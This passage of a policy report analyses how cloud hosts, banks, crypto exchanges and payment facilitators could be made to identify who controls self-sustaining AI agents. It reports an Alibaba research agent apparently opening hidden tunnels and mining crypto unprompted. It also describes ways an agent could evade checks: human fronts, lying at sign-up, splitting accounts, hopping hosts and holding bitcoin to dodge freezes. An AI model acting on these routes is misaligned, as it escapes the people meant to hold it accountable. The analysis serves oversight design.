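The binding rule came instead from export-control law. The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the host ships nothing to the customer.

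The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, to close this gap. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access to controlled technology and penalize violations. The Senate has its own version, and IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that it defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. The bill had not become law as of November 18, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

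On November 15, BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency is still taking comments. It took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the center will give companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," the measure BIS uses for chips, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 units each. WilmerHale calls that notably low, and it may be for an AI company, but an agent that rents one machine would fall far below it.

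The rule is still a useful model for drafting a duty aimed at agents, because it deals with customers who hide behind other customers. It counts computing power that a restricted company gets through an intermediary, and it adds together data centers that share workloads. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters should keep records of a foreign data center's customer checks, including whether restricted persons own or control its customers. According to WilmerHale, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a violation if the data center can't or won't supply enough information. Hosts that want chips therefore have a reason to ask who owns their larger customers.

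WilmerHale questions whether BIS had the legal authority for all of this, given that BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. Congress may settle part of the question. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. The act includes provisions against Chinese AI firms remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers.

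### China and the European Union

China comes closest to requiring a check that an agent would encounter. Its Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, requires companies that provide cloud services, server hosting or domain registration to obtain a user's real identity and to refuse anyone who doesn't give it. The duty applies regardless of the customer's nationality or the size of the server. A Chinese host that obeyed the law would therefore refuse an agent that applied for a server in its own right.

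An agent might still get server access through a person who acts as its front. The same law bans people from illegally selling, renting or lending their internet accounts, so its drafters evidently expected some people to do this. The system's drawback is that nobody can lawfully rent a server anonymously, in a country whose government also uses real-name records to police speech.

The EU requires some online services to check who their customers are, but it does not require cloud hosts to identify everyone who rents a server. Under its Digital Services Act, online marketplaces must collect and try to verify the identity of traders who sell through them. A cybersecurity directive known as NIS2 requires domain registrars to keep verified records of who registers a name. An agent could therefore face an identity check when selling goods through a European marketplace but not when renting the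 server it runs on.

### What a host can see without reading customer data

Three months before Commerce published its proposal, researchers had set out a fuller scheme for the largest customers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that US hosts identify anyone who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. They measured computing power by the total number of arithmetic operations, which a host can work out from the hours it already bills:

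**operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × operations per second per chip**

A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²² in a year of nonstop use. At that rate, one chip would take about 3,200 years to reach the provisional reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations that Executive Order 14110 set for training a model. Egan and Heim suggested starting lower, at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, but an agent on a single server would not reach that in practice either.

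Above the threshold, the host would collect a company's registration papers, the names of its directors, and identity documents for its beneficial owners. It would also ask what the computing power was for and watch for changes. One of the listed warning signs, an unclear source of funding, would fit a self-sustaining agent very well. The host could demand an explanation from the customer and cut off access if none came.

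Egan and Heim wanted hosts to do this without opening customers' files. A host knows how many chip-hours a customer uses, what kind of cluster it ordered and how the chips connect, and these tend to differ between training a model and running one. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which gives hosts four roles: securing their infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. They argue that hosts can tell whether a job is large-scale training or inference, and how much computing power it has used, mostly from information they already hold.

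Both facts help a regulator find an AI company training a large model, but they are little help in identifying who controls a small server. A program that runs every few minutes, calls a model and posts some text might belong to a self-sustaining agent or to a shop with a chatbot, and the bill would look much the same either way.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagined a model that behaved like a computer worm, gathering computing power to copy itself, and wrote that hosts should make sure that anyone given access is a legitimate legal entity. Such an agent would probably escape their proposed checks by spreading over many small accounts, all far below their threshold. They expected developers to split up large projects in this way, much as bank customers split cash deposits to avoid reports. They proposed that hosts share information about customers, but warned that US antitrust law might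 restrict this.

The footnote's standard is also too low. A shell company is a legitimate legal entity, and an agent could operate through one whose only director had stopped paying attention. To exclude self-sustaining agents, a law would have to require that a living person actually control the account.

### One agent signs up under the 2024 proposal

The agent in the earlier example runs an open-weight model and earns stablecoins by writing product descriptions. Suppose Commerce had put its 2024 proposal into force and the agent wanted a server from a US host.

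1. The host works out whether the product falls under the rule. A rented server does, because the customer can run any software on it. Access to a model through its developer's interface probably does not. Wilson Sonsini read the definition as leaving out software with predefined tasks, although it noted that Commerce also seemed to want to include proxy and domain-name services, which don't fit the definition well.

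2. The host sorts foreign customers from American ones. An agent has no nationality. If it claims to be a person in Ohio and the host accepts that, it avoids the checks designed for foreigners.

3. If the agent gives a foreign address, or the host checks everyone to be safe, the host verifies the customer's identity. An agent that answers truthfully stops here, since it has an email address and a wallet but no passport and no beneficial owner to name. An agent that lies might get past a careless host, as one got past GitHub's sign-up in AISI's tests.

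4. If a front applies instead, the documents are genuine and the front names himself as the owner. The host now has its reasonable belief and has obeyed the law.

5. Once the account is open, the host watches for the training of large models. The agent only runs a finished model, so there is nothing to report.

6. Commerce could order the account closed if a foreign person used it for hacking. Writing product descriptions gives it no grounds.

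The proposal would therefore have stopped an agent that had no human to put forward and did not lie about it. It would have missed most other agents, which isn't surprising, since Commerce wrote it to catch foreign hackers and foreign AI developers.

The proposal could still have been useful in a case like that of Molty21, the agent that rented a server with bitcoin and launched a second agent on it. If the seller had been a US host, it would have had to verify its foreign customer's identity, and Molty21's developer, Roland Bewick of New Zealand, could have passed with his own documents. The second agent would still have started up, but the host would have had Bewick's name on file, and the authorities could have contacted him if the agent misbehaved.

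### What a duty written for agents would add

The most obvious change would be to drop the tests for nationality and size, and require a verified person behind every server that can run unattended. A legislature could exempt students and short experiments by requiring the check only after two weeks. An agent might then move to a new host every 13 days to avoid the check. The agent in the earlier example saves $2 a day and needs $40 to start again, so it would save only $26 between moves and run out of money. An agent with a higher income could keep moving for as long as it found new hosts.

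A check at sign-up also goes out of date. An owner who was real and attentive in January may have lost interest by June, which is one of the more likely ways for an agent to end up with nobody in charge. A host could ask the named person to confirm every month, in a live check, that they are still responsible for the account. An email wouldn't be enough, because the agent may be reading the inbox.

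Monthly confirmation would also make fronts more expensive, because a front who has to appear every month can charge every month instead of once. The agent in the example has $60 when its account closes after 30 days. If its front charged $25 for the monthly confirmation, the agent would have $35 left and could not afford the $40 restart.

Resellers need separate rules because the original host knows the reseller but may never learn who the final customer is. Under the 2024 proposal, US hosts would have to drop foreign resellers that ran no identity checks, and a duty covering AI agents could apply the same rule to domestic resellers. It could also adopt the presumption in the November 2026 export rule, so that a reseller that couldn't identify its customers would be presumed to serve customers it should have refused. This would give large suppliers power over small ones they don't own. For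 example, a developer whose models reached agents through PayPerQ, the reseller that sold Molty21 its credits, could refuse to supply PayPerQ unless it checked its customers.

The biggest gap in the 2024 proposal may be that it leaves out model access, which is what an agent has the most trouble getting elsewhere. For customers who buy directly from a developer, a check could be tied to their existing account. The check would not cover agents that run open-weight models.

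These additions would be much more expensive than anything Egan and Heim proposed. They expected a low regulatory burden because only a few customers of a few very large companies would cross their threshold. A duty on small accounts would reach hobbyists, small shops and the low-cost hosts that serve them. A $2 check would be negligible on a contract to train a frontier model, but it would take 40% of the first month's revenue from a $5 server. Monthly confirmations would add to the cost, and some honest customers would lose their websites because they were on vacation when the request arrived.

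### Encryption and the Fourth Amendment

Lu's article makes the most developed constitutional case against monitoring by hosts. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. A cloud host is a private company, but Lu argues that a court could treat it as the government's agent if it monitored customers only because the law required it to.

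The strength of a customer's privacy claim would depend on what the host had to look at. US courts have generally held that people lose much of their protection for information they hand to a business. Lu thinks this may well cover records of how much computing power a customer used, but she doubts that it covers files the customer has encrypted. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys and sell "confidential computing," which isolates data in the hardware so that even the host can't read it while a program is running. Lu argues that customers who use these tools can reasonably expect privacy, because they have taken deliberate steps to keep the host out.

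To read such data, a host would have to write code that gives it access. Lu argues that a law requiring this would violate the First Amendment, because writing code is a form of expression and the government can't normally force people to express things. She is much less concerned about requiring routine reports of objective facts, such as processing power used or the length of a training run.

Most of this doesn't affect an identity check. A host can ask for a name, a payment source and a person who will answer for the account without decrypting anything. A duty to detect and report self-sustaining agents would be easier to challenge, because the host would have to judge what its customer is, perhaps from data it has promised not to read. Lu makes a similar criticism of the 2024 proposal, which would have required hosts to flag models by their dangerous capabilities but didn't explain who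 would determine those capabilities or how. A legislature worried about a court challenge would do better to require a verified person behind every server than to require hosts to find agents.

A law student made these arguments about rules that mostly never took effect, and judges may disagree. Requiring identification for every small server could also draw objections that Lu's analysis of computing records doesn't settle, particularly from people who publish anonymously.

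### Would the checks catch only the honest?

In 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued more broadly against customer checks across AI services. It breaks the case for these checks into eight premises and argues that they do not hold for AI. Two of the premises are that regulators can identify the risky transactions and that detection will lead to enforcement.

Cato's main example is an AI lab that has to question and monitor customers who do cybersecurity work. A tester hired by a rural hospital and a member of a ransomware gang might type the same request, so the lab would have to find out who they were, and only the tester would answer truthfully. Cato concludes that such a system would "filter for candor, more so than criminality." Anyone who failed the check could spread the work over several accounts or providers, or use an open-weight model.

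The objection applies to agents too, as step 4 of the sign-up showed. But a false identity costs money, which affects a poor customer much more than a rich one. A ransomware gang that makes millions won't notice an extra $30, but in the first section's arithmetic that was enough to stop an agent with a thin margin. Customer checks could therefore do little against organized crime and still be quite effective against agents that barely break even. They would become less effective as agents learned to earn more.

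Cato also cites banks' compliance costs of $59 billion in a single year, with 28 million reports that led to only 275 investigations by the US tax agency. That count understates the reports' value because it leaves out other agencies that use them, but it is still a reason to be wary of making hosts report every customer who looks odd. A duty to refuse accounts that no one accepts responsibility for would not require any reports.

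The privacy objections are harder to answer. Cato warns that detailed logs of customers' security work would show a thief who is testing which systems and where the weak points are. A host that only checks identity would hold less sensitive records, and it could hold less information if an outside service verified the documents and told the host only that the customer had passed. Someone would still have to keep a record linking the person to the account so that the authorities could find the person later. Dissidents and whistleblowers who have good reasons to rent a server anonymously would lose that option at law-abiding hosts, and an agent would try to claim any exemption made for them.

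Cato wants governments to test tougher penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity before they turn to customer checks. That order makes sense for human criminals, but penalties can't deter an agent whose owner has disappeared. They might still deter the people who rent out their names to such an agent.

Cato accepts customer checks in one situation, when a lab gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. Legislators could require customer checks for everyone who buys access to the strongest models, and exempt small servers and weaker models. Far fewer people would have to show identification. But agents that could work well enough with an open-weight model would switch to one, and the hosts renting them machines would not have to ask who controlled the agents.

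## What could banks, card networks and crypto exchanges be required to check?

Banks and crypto exchanges already have to identify their customers, so an AI agent can hold an account only through a person or company. The main gap is stablecoin payments between self-custody wallets, because no company involved has a clear duty to ask who is paying. As of December 2026, neither the new US stablecoin law nor the European Union's rules would close that gap.

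### Who can open a bank account

Before a US bank opens an account for an individual, it must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number, such as a taxpayer or passport number. It must then verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have applied the same standard to cloud hosts.

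Under the rules, only a "person" can be a customer, meaning an individual, company, trust or other body that the law recognizes. An AI agent is none of these. When somebody opens an account for a group with no legal existence, such as an informal club, the bank treats that individual as the customer. By the same logic, a human who opens an account for an agent is the bank's customer, whatever the agent does with the account.

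An agent could instead use a company's account. When a company first becomes a customer, the bank has to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of it and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. Even a company whose owners had all disappeared would therefore need to name a living manager. But the bank can usually rely on the company's answers unless it has reason to doubt them. It also has little to check them against, because in March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted US companies from reporting their owners to the federal ownership register.

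Banks must also send FinCEN a suspicious activity report when transactions of $5,000 or more seem to involve illegal money or have no apparent lawful purpose. The agent in the earlier example earns $5 a day from lawful work, so it would need 1,000 days to earn $5,000. A bank that files a report is not required to close the account.

None of these duties depends on who or what operates an account day to day. Agents are difficult to recognize, and even a bank that recognized one would have no rule requiring it to refuse the agent if its owner had passed the checks. Monthly confirmation from the named person would help, as it would at a cloud host.

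### Crypto exchanges and the travel rule

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets international standards against money laundering, which countries write into their own laws. Since 2019 its standards have covered businesses that exchange, transfer or safeguard crypto for other people. Countries are supposed to license or register these businesses and make them identify customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

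Under FATF's "travel rule", an exchange that sends crypto to another exchange must pass on the sender's and recipient's names and wallet addresses, along with further details that identify the sender. Countries can require less information for transfers below $1,000. The US threshold for passing on details is $3,000. According to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal that would have cut the threshold sharply for international payments and written crypto into the rule. The example agent's monthly costs are $90, far below either threshold.

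US law treats a crypto exchange as a money transmitter, which must register with FinCEN, verify its customers' identities and report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more. The rule requiring banks to identify a company's beneficial owners does not cover exchanges, though many exchanges ask companies the same questions.

These duties do not extend to someone who only spends their own crypto. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from an academic network, the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), traces this to FinCEN's 2013 guidance. That guidance counted "exchangers" and "administrators" of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not "users." Regulation has therefore concentrated on the points where people swap crypto for ordinary money, which an agent avoids if it earns and spends crypto without swapping it.

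### Visa's and Mastercard's rules for agents

Card networks set private rules that banks and payment companies accept by contract. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, Visa now requires any platform through which a user sends an agent shopping to register with the network. The platform must authenticate the user's instruction, keep the agent within limits that match it, and record each transaction. Mastercard's Agent Pay program, announced in 2025, similarly registers and verifies agents before they can pay.

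Both networks assume that a user has told the agent what to buy. If the instruction was to keep a server running, a platform that had authenticated and stored that instruction might still be following the rules long after the owner stopped checking on the agent. The rules also don't catch an agent that uses no registered platform and types a card number into a checkout page, because to the network this looks like an ordinary online purchase.

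Banks have limited financial reason to check more closely. Under US consumer law, a customer who gives an agent the credentials to make transfers has presumably authorized what it does with them, even if it goes further than the customer intended. Business customers bear even more of the risk. If a company and its bank agree on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the company is generally bound even by unauthorized payments. An agent with a shell company's passwords could therefore pay bills for years at little risk to the bank.

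Credit cards give consumers more room to dispute a purchase, and merchants usually bear the loss. Merchants, or the platforms that contract with them, may therefore end up with the strongest commercial reason to ask whether a human wanted the purchase.

### Following a dollar from the customer to the server

Suppose a shop owes the example agent a dollar for a product description, and the agent wants to spend it on its server.

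If the money moves by bank or card, the shop pays through a payment processor, which verifies the seller before paying out. The money arrives in a bank account, and the host charges a card linked to that account. The agent needs a person or company at each step, and either the processor or the bank could withhold the money.

**To pay the host by stablecoin through a crypto exchange**, the shop sends a dollar's worth of USDC, a stablecoin issued by Circle, to an account at the exchange. The exchange has already identified the account holder. It sells the USDC and sends the dollar to a bank account. The bank, which has also checked the holder's identity, then pays the host. Circle could also freeze the USDC before the exchange sells it.

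A stablecoin payment can move between self-custody wallets, so it never passes through an account that somebody had to open. The shop sends USDC straight to the agent's wallet, and the agent then pays the host through the x402 protocol. Molty21, the agent that rented a server for a second agent, used a similar route with bitcoin.

| Route | Company | Must it check identity? | Can it stop the money? |
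|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or card | Payment processor | Yes, the seller's | Yes, by withholding the payout |
| Bank or card | Bank | Yes, the customer's and a company's beneficial owners' | Yes |
| Exchange | Crypto exchange | Yes, the account holder's | Yes |
| Exchange | Bank that receives the dollars | Yes | Yes |
| Exchange or self-custody | Stablecoin issuer | Only for customers who deal with it directly | Yes, by freezing the tokens |
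| Self-custody | x402 facilitator | No clear duty | It can refuse to process a payment but cannot seize the balance |
| All three | US cloud host | No general duty for a small server | It can refuse payment or close the account |

The first two routes usually leave a name on file, even if the name belongs to a front. On the third route, the host may eventually sell its USDC at an exchange, but the exchange will check the host, not the agent that paid the host.

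### What an x402 facilitator sees

An x402 payment usually passes through a facilitator, a business that checks payments for sellers and submits them to the blockchain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, describe the process:

1. The agent's software requests something from a server, which replies with a price, the currency it accepts and the wallet to pay.
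2. The software repeats the request with a signed authorization for that payment.
3. The server asks the facilitator whether the signature, amount and recipient are correct.
4. The server prepares what the agent ordered.
5. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
6. Once the payment goes through, the server delivers.

Nobody in this exchange needs the payer's name, but the facilitator does learn something about the purchase. *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on privacy in the protocol, notes that each payment request includes the web address of the purchase, a description and a reason, all in plain text. A facilitator could see that one wallet was buying model calls and server time around the clock, though an agent trying to hide this could give a misleading reason.

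*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer made with the same type of signed authorization. To find out what a wallet had bought, an investigator would need the seller's or the facilitator's records.

Facilitators are also few. Wang and colleagues tested 15 that together handle 99% of x402 transactions and serve more than 360,000 buyers. A law could therefore reach almost all x402 transactions through a small group of gatekeepers. But the protocol is open, so sellers that disliked the checks could verify and submit their own payments, and such a law might make the market less concentrated.

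It is also unclear whether existing US law covers facilitators. In the version for Ethereum-style blockchains, the tokens move directly from the buyer's wallet to the seller's, and the facilitator only submits the buyer's signed order. It never holds the money, which weakens the argument that it is transmitting money for somebody else. Congress could settle this by naming facilitators in a statute.

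Payment facilitators first need to improve their basic checks. Every facilitator that Wang and colleagues tested broke at least one of eight security rules, and the team found 31 new vulnerabilities. Some let a buyer receive a service without paying, which an agent short of money could exploit. Coinbase and the other companies acknowledged the problems and adopted fixes.

Payments over x402 average about 27 cents. Wang and colleagues cite a tracking site that counted more than 150 million transactions worth over $40 million in total. At $2 per identity check, checking every payment would cost more than the payments are worth, but checking each of the site's roughly 400,000 buyers once would cost $800,000, or 2% of all the money x402 had processed. The number of people probably differs from the number of buyers counted, since one person can use several wallets.

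### Stablecoin issuers under the GENIUS Act

The issuer is the only company on the third route that can take the agent's money. Allen and colleagues report that Circle and Tether, which issue USDC and USDT, can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions requests. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on July 18, 2025, requires US issuers to follow bank-style rules on money laundering and sanctions and to have the technical ability to freeze or seize illicit tokens.

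The GENIUS Act takes effect on January 18, 2027. National Law Review's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule* reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, finished its main rule on October 21, 2026. It covers matters such as reserves and redemption. Money laundering is left to other rules, which were still unfinished in early November, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026).

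The most relevant proposed rule, which FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office issued on April 8, 2026, covers payment stablecoin issuers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says it would require issuers to maintain the ability to block, freeze and reject impermissible transactions. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) explains that compliance programs would have to cover a token's whole life, including its use after the first buyer passes it on.

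Identity checks would be much narrower. In June 2026, FinCEN and the banking regulators proposed that stablecoin issuers identify only the customers they serve directly. The agencies provisionally rejected a "global" duty to check customers as unfeasible, Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*. An agent could receive USDC from a shop and spend it with a hosting provider without ever dealing with Circle, which issues USDC. Circle would then not have to identify the agent.

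Keely (2026) reported on November 19, in *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK*, that regulators had sent rules on stablecoin issuance and money laundering to the White House for final approval. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the April proposal would take effect 12 months after the final rule is published. Even if the government published the final rule in December 2026, issuers would not have to comply until December 2027, unless the final version shortened the delay.

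A power to freeze illicit tokens would not cover the tokens of an AI agent that has done nothing illicit but has no one responsible for it. Congress would have to create a legal ground for freezing them. For example, it could let an issuer freeze a wallet if a host reported that the wallet was paying for an unclaimed server and nobody came forward within 30 days. Some honest people would miss the notice, so the issuer would need a quick way to release their money.

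An agent could also limit its losses from a freeze by holding most of its savings in bitcoin. The example agent has $60 after a month. If it keeps $6 in USDC for the next two days' costs and the rest in bitcoin, a freeze on its USDC leaves it with $54, enough for the $40 restart. But a 30% fall in bitcoin's price would reduce the $54 to about $38, too little to restart.

Models may lean toward this arrangement even when they aren't trying to avoid a freeze. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a pro-bitcoin think tank, which gave 36 models open-ended decisions about money in 9,000 scenarios. The models chose stablecoins for payments 53% of the time and bitcoin for long-term savings 79% of the time. The choices were hypothetical, and the institute has an obvious interest in the bitcoin result.

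An agent could also avoid a freeze by using a stablecoin whose issuer ignores US law. The GENIUS Act will make such tokens harder to spend. From July 18, 2028, exchanges and other crypto service providers may not deal in stablecoins that fail to comply, according to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). The ban would not stop an agent from paying a foreign host directly with one.

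### The European Union's rules

The EU regulates the same businesses somewhat more strictly. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to stablecoin issuers since June 30, 2024, and to exchanges and other crypto service providers since December 30, 2024. Exchanges that were already operating could have until July 1, 2026 to get a license.

The EU's version of the travel rule also took effect on December 30, 2024. It has no minimum amount, so an exchange must pass on the sender's and recipient's details even for a one-euro transfer. When a customer moves more than €1,000 between an exchange and a self-custody wallet, the exchange must verify whether the customer owns or controls that wallet. An agent that withdrew its $60 every month would stay far below that limit, so the exchange would record the wallet's address but would not have to verify that the customer controlled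 it.

From July 10, 2027, a new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will ban crypto businesses from offering anonymous accounts or handling coins designed to hide who paid whom. It will also require them to identify customers even for one-off transactions below €1,000, which would help against an agent that used a different exchange for each small swap.

The regulation does not ban self-custody wallets, and it exempts companies that supply wallet software without controlling the money. No business is required to check anyone when a payment goes directly between two self-custody wallets. European law therefore puts more checks on an agent's second route, through an exchange, but not on the third, between self-custody wallets.

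Wu similarly argues that existing rules can make a company responsible for an agent it deploys, but are hard to apply when an anonymous developer runs one on decentralized infrastructure.

### Why Marino and Juels think crypto changes the risk

Companies are also giving agents access to cards and bank accounts, so an agent doesn't need crypto to spend money. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that crypto still creates new kinds of harm. They start from four properties: nobody can generally freeze an account or halt a payment, nobody can reverse a final payment, wallets carry no names, and smart contracts can pay a supplier automatically, so buyer and seller don't have to trust each other.

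Marino and Juels group the resulting dangers under three headings. "Autonomy" means an agent can keep acting because nobody can take its money or undo what it did. "Anonymity" means investigators can't connect a wallet to an agent, or even tell that software is using the wallet. "Automaticity" means an agent can recruit suppliers and helpers who wouldn't extend credit to a stranger.

The main example is an agent whose owner tells it to increase its crypto holdings however it likes. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Shutting down the agent would not end the scheme, because the contract would keep accepting victims' money. It's also possible that nobody would know which agent to shut down.

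Marino and Juels point out that a well-intentioned business selling computing power might unknowingly serve a dangerous agent, or might sell through a smart contract without checking its buyers at all. In that case, the seller would have to build any customer check into its software.

An agent that Alibaba's researchers were developing reportedly opened hidden network tunnels and mined crypto without instructions to do so. This is a worrying sign that an agent may look for money on its own. But the agent was using Alibaba's computers, so the case is closer to theft than to a business that pays its own costs.

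Marino and Juels acknowledge that authorities have some control where people exchange crypto for money or goods, and through stablecoin freezes. They argue that an agent can still choose lax exchanges and issuers, or use mixers, which obscure where money came from. This is true, but each workaround would reduce the agent's profit. Their point about frozen accounts also fits bitcoin much better than the stablecoins that agents mostly use.

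They suggest testing models for their ability to use crypto before release, monitoring the blockchain for signs of agents, and building kill switches into smart contracts that agents create. Wallets could require a second signature from a human or a more trusted agent. Stablecoin companies could ask for a biometric check before allowing an unusual payment. Most of these measures need a cooperative developer or wallet company. The biometric check is the easiest to require of providers, but a stablecoin company would first need some way to contact the holder of an anonymous wallet.

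### IC3's "unstoppable" agents

The extreme case is an agent that nobody can shut down. Allen and colleagues call such agents "unstoppable autonomous agents" in their June 2026 survey, which Juels co-edited. Someone could deliberately deploy one, or an ordinary service agent could escape its controls and copy itself.

The survey does not claim that self-sustaining AI agents exist, and it reports that agents cannot yet copy themselves onto outside infrastructure. It also disputes that a wallet makes an agent independent. According to Crypto Valley Journal's summary, a wallet automates payments by letting software make them without human approval for each one, but this does not make the software autonomous.

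Allen and colleagues propose safeguards for agents on decentralized networks in general. Some set limits in advance, such as a cap on how much a wallet can spend or how many payments it can make in a given time. Others respond when something looks wrong. For example, a "circuit breaker" would suspend an agent's permissions if it suddenly spent faster than usual or departed from its declared behavior. Allen and colleagues prefer these safeguards to reputation scores, which fall only after the damage is done.

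A spending cap of $2 a day would prevent the example agent from paying its daily expenses of $3, but it would also make the wallet useless for most other purposes. A cap of $50 would not affect the agent at all. A circuit breaker, which halts unusual spending, would not stop an agent that pays the same bill every day. Both measures would do more against a hijacked agent that was emptying its wallet.

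Someone who wants an agent to survive would also choose a wallet without these limits. One response is to build the limits into the payment itself. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) proposes software on the blockchain that checks each stablecoin transfer against a set of rules before letting it through. If hosts accepted only payments that had passed these checks, an agent would have to satisfy the rules whichever wallet it used.

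Allen and colleagues leave open the hardest question, which is what technical and institutional mechanisms could detect and shut down an unstoppable agent on infrastructure that no single party controls. They are equally unsure about liability, because US enforcement targets the service's operator, and an agent that manages its own transactions may not have one.

### Checking the wallet or the server

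The simplest way to cover the third route would be to make facilitators identify anyone who spends more than a set amount. If the limit were $50 a month, the example agent would cross it on day 17. But a wallet costs almost nothing to create, so the agent could stay under the limit by spending $45 a month from each of two wallets. A facilitator might connect the wallets, but only if it handled payments from both and knew that they were for the same server.

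The host always knows which server a payment is for. It could add up the payments for each server, whichever wallets they came from, and require a verified person once the total passed the limit. The agent would then have to split its work across several servers, which costs more than splitting its money across wallets. A host also couldn't escape the duty by processing its own x402 payments.

This kind of rule would still allow anonymous payment for small purchases, such as a single article or a few model calls, but not for renting a server for months.

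## Can a provider tell that its customer is an AI agent?

Providers can sometimes tell that software is operating an account, but many honest customers now use agents, so software operation is weak evidence that an agent is self-sustaining. Providers can usually check that a real person's name is on the account, but they can't reliably tell whether that person is still in control. A law could avoid part of this problem by requiring customers to prove that someone is in control, instead of making providers guess.

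### Software, names and control

A provider looking for self-sustaining agents could ask whether software operates the account, whether a real person is accountable for it, and whether that person is still in control. The answer is often yes to one question and no to another for the same account.

| Who is using the account | Does software operate it? | Does a real person answer for it? | Is that person in control? |
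|---|---|---|---|
| A customer who logs in herself | No | Yes | Yes |
| An assistant that pays a customer's bills | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent whose developer has lost interest | Yes | Yes, on paper | No |
| An agent that pays a front | Yes | Yes, on paper | No |
| An agent with an invented identity | Yes | No | No |

A provider that refused every account operated by software would also turn away legitimate agents, such as assistants that pay bills. According to PYMNTS's *Sumsub Adds AI Agent Verification to Know Your Agent Framework* (2026), fraud systems already tend to treat shopping agents as suspicious because they work around the clock and keep retrying, as an attacker would. Refusing software-operated accounts makes even less sense for a cloud host, since people rent servers to run software.

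Software is also hard to recognize. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss CAPTCHAs, which they consider unreliable, and monitoring for actions too fast for a person. A speed test would miss any agent that worked slowly.

Asking for a real person's name is more useful, and banks already do it, but the answer can go out of date. In ITPro's *Your customers just gave a bot access to their wallet*, Harry Varatharasan, whose company sells identity checks, gives the example of an agent that keeps renewing software licenses nobody approved. The payments clear and nothing looks suspicious, but the seller can't tell whether the agent still has anyone's permission.

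Control matters most because it determines whether anyone will stop the agent when something goes wrong. A developer who still checks on an agent can switch it off when a host complains, while one who has lost interest may never read the complaint. A provider can't observe control directly, and recent logins and prompt email replies are poor evidence of it because the agent could produce both.

### Agents in customers' bank accounts

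In October 2026, several of the largest US banks found outside AI agents operating in their customers' accounts. In many cases, customers had given an agent their username and password, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, which draws on reporting by Axios. The banks had never vetted these agents, and the banks' terms generally require customers to log in themselves. Some agents also did things their users hadn't approved, such as calling a bank to make a complaint. The agents weren't hacking accounts or emptying them.

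According to Mother Jones, a senior bank official told Axios that banks had trouble telling agents apart and knowing whether an agent was acting for the customer or had gone rogue. TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* adds that banks struggled even to tell agents from humans.

Part of the confusion is about the word "unauthorized," because most of these agents had the customer's permission but not the bank's. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, made this distinction in response to the report and wrote that such cases were "in no way cyberattacks." He suggested that cautious banks give agents read-only access, so that an agent could comment on someone's spending but not spend money. Mother Jones, citing the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America have restricted agents' access, and that many banks allow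 only some tools to read account data.

Read-only access would stop a self-sustaining agent from paying its bills through the account, but only if the agent used the bank's interface for agents. An agent with the customer's password could log in as the customer, and the bank would again have to tell software from people by behavior.

Most of the evidence comes from one news report that relies partly on unnamed officials, and it doesn't include a count of the agents that banks found or an estimate of how many they missed. Charles Schwab's chief executive told reporters that he expects a daily report on how often the firm has blocked agents. That number will be hard to interpret, because it can rise when more agents arrive or when the firm gets better at spotting them. Morgan Stanley told CBS News that it had observed no unauthorized agent activity, but a bank that can't reliably recognize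 agents could have missed some.

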